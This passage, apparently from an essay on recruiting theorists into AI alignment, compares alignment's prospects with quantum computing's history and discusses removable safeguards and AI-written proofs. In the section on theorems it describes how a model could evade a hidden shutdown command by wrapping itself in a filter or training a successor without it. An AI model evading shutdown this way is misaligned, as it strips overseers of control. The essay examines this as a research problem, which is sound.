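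Faster progress worries Nielsen because any deep understanding of nature can be used for harm, including harm nobody foresaw. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. He thinks a highly capable AI would find such surprises much faster than people do, and that safeguards built into the AI are too easy to remove. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, but acknowledged that further training might undo the precaution.

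He would put more effort into protecting the world outside the machine. The United States spends more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, building codes and alarms, but nobody tries to make matches that can't start a harmful fire. Post-quantum ciphers similarly protect data from Shor's algorithm.

Nielsen's argument is convincing about research that companies would pay for anyway, but some alignment research doesn't fit that description. For example, a proof that no feasible test can find certain flaws would probably make customers more cautious. He also gives no count to support his impression that nearly all the work serves business goals. On his view, the effect of an influx would depend on what the newcomers worked on, and recruiting them through AI companies would be the worst approach.

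### What people would do if AI proves the theorems

Aaronson describes a problem for which human theorists might still be needed. A company could train a model to shut down whenever it receives a secret command, and use cryptography to hide the command so well that even the model couldn't find it. But the model could evade the command without finding it, either by running inside a simple program that blocks anything resembling a shutdown command or by training a successor that lacks the weakness. The company wants a command that can't be removed, or that a model could remove only by damaging its own abilities, and Aaronson doesn't know how to define that precisely. Until someone does, even an AI system that is excellent at proofs can't prove that such a command exists.

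AI systems may learn to propose good definitions too. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues now spends more time formulating problems because AI handles the details, but expects AI to surpass people at formulation within about a year. Even then, somebody would have to judge whether a definition captures what people want, and that judgement shouldn't be left to the system whose behaviour is in question.

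People will also have to understand the results. Another respondent said a project had stalled for several weeks because of a relevant paper written entirely by AI. The respondent couldn't work out what the paper's main theorem meant, and none of its human authors could explain it clearly. A computer can check that a proof is correct, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the theorem covers.

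This kind of work requires experience. Hiring managers in AI safety expected demand for junior staff who run routine experiments to fall within two to five years, and they found that senior engineers benefited more from AI tools because they could recognise bad code. About 85% of the people in the mathematics survey were graduate students. The mathematicians under most pressure to leave are therefore the ones alignment organisations find hardest to use. Tenured professors could supervise others, but they have the least reason to move.

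### Two and a half years for the theory, thirty for the test

The table shows how long after April 1994 quantum computing took to reach several stages, and when alignment would reach comparable stages if a result like Shor's appeared in December 2026 and each stage took as long.

| Stage in quantum computing | Time after Shor's result | Same interval from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST group submits its paper on a quantum gate | 15 months | Early 2028 |
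| US Army calls for research proposals | 18 months | Mid-2028 |
| Theorists prove the threshold theorem | About 2½ years | Mid-2029 |
| Caltech opens its theory institute | About 6 years | About 2032 |
| Google shows that a larger code works better | About 30 years | About 2057 |

Some forecasts leave little time for this. In April 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass people by the end of that year. By the end of 2025, they expected this to take a few years longer. If such a forecast is right, researchers might have time to prove something like the threshold theorem, but they could not wait for an institute to train a new generation.

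Alignment should be able to move faster than quantum computing in some respects. Quantum computing researchers spent most of the thirty years building better qubits, whereas alignment researchers can test many ideas on existing models. Other groups reproduced emergent misalignment within months, for example. AI could also shorten the search for proofs. But university theorists were slow to take up the debate theorem, and nobody can test a method on a system more capable than any yet built.

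Noise in quantum computers delayed the use of Shor's algorithm to break encryption, which gave cryptographers time to replace RSA. Alignment has no such safeguard, because AI companies can build a more capable model without solving alignment first.

If AI timelines are short, the most useful recruits would be people who could contribute almost immediately. Even Preskill, an experienced physicist, needed about a year to learn quantum computing. A doctoral student who starts in August 2027 will probably graduate in 2032 or 2033.
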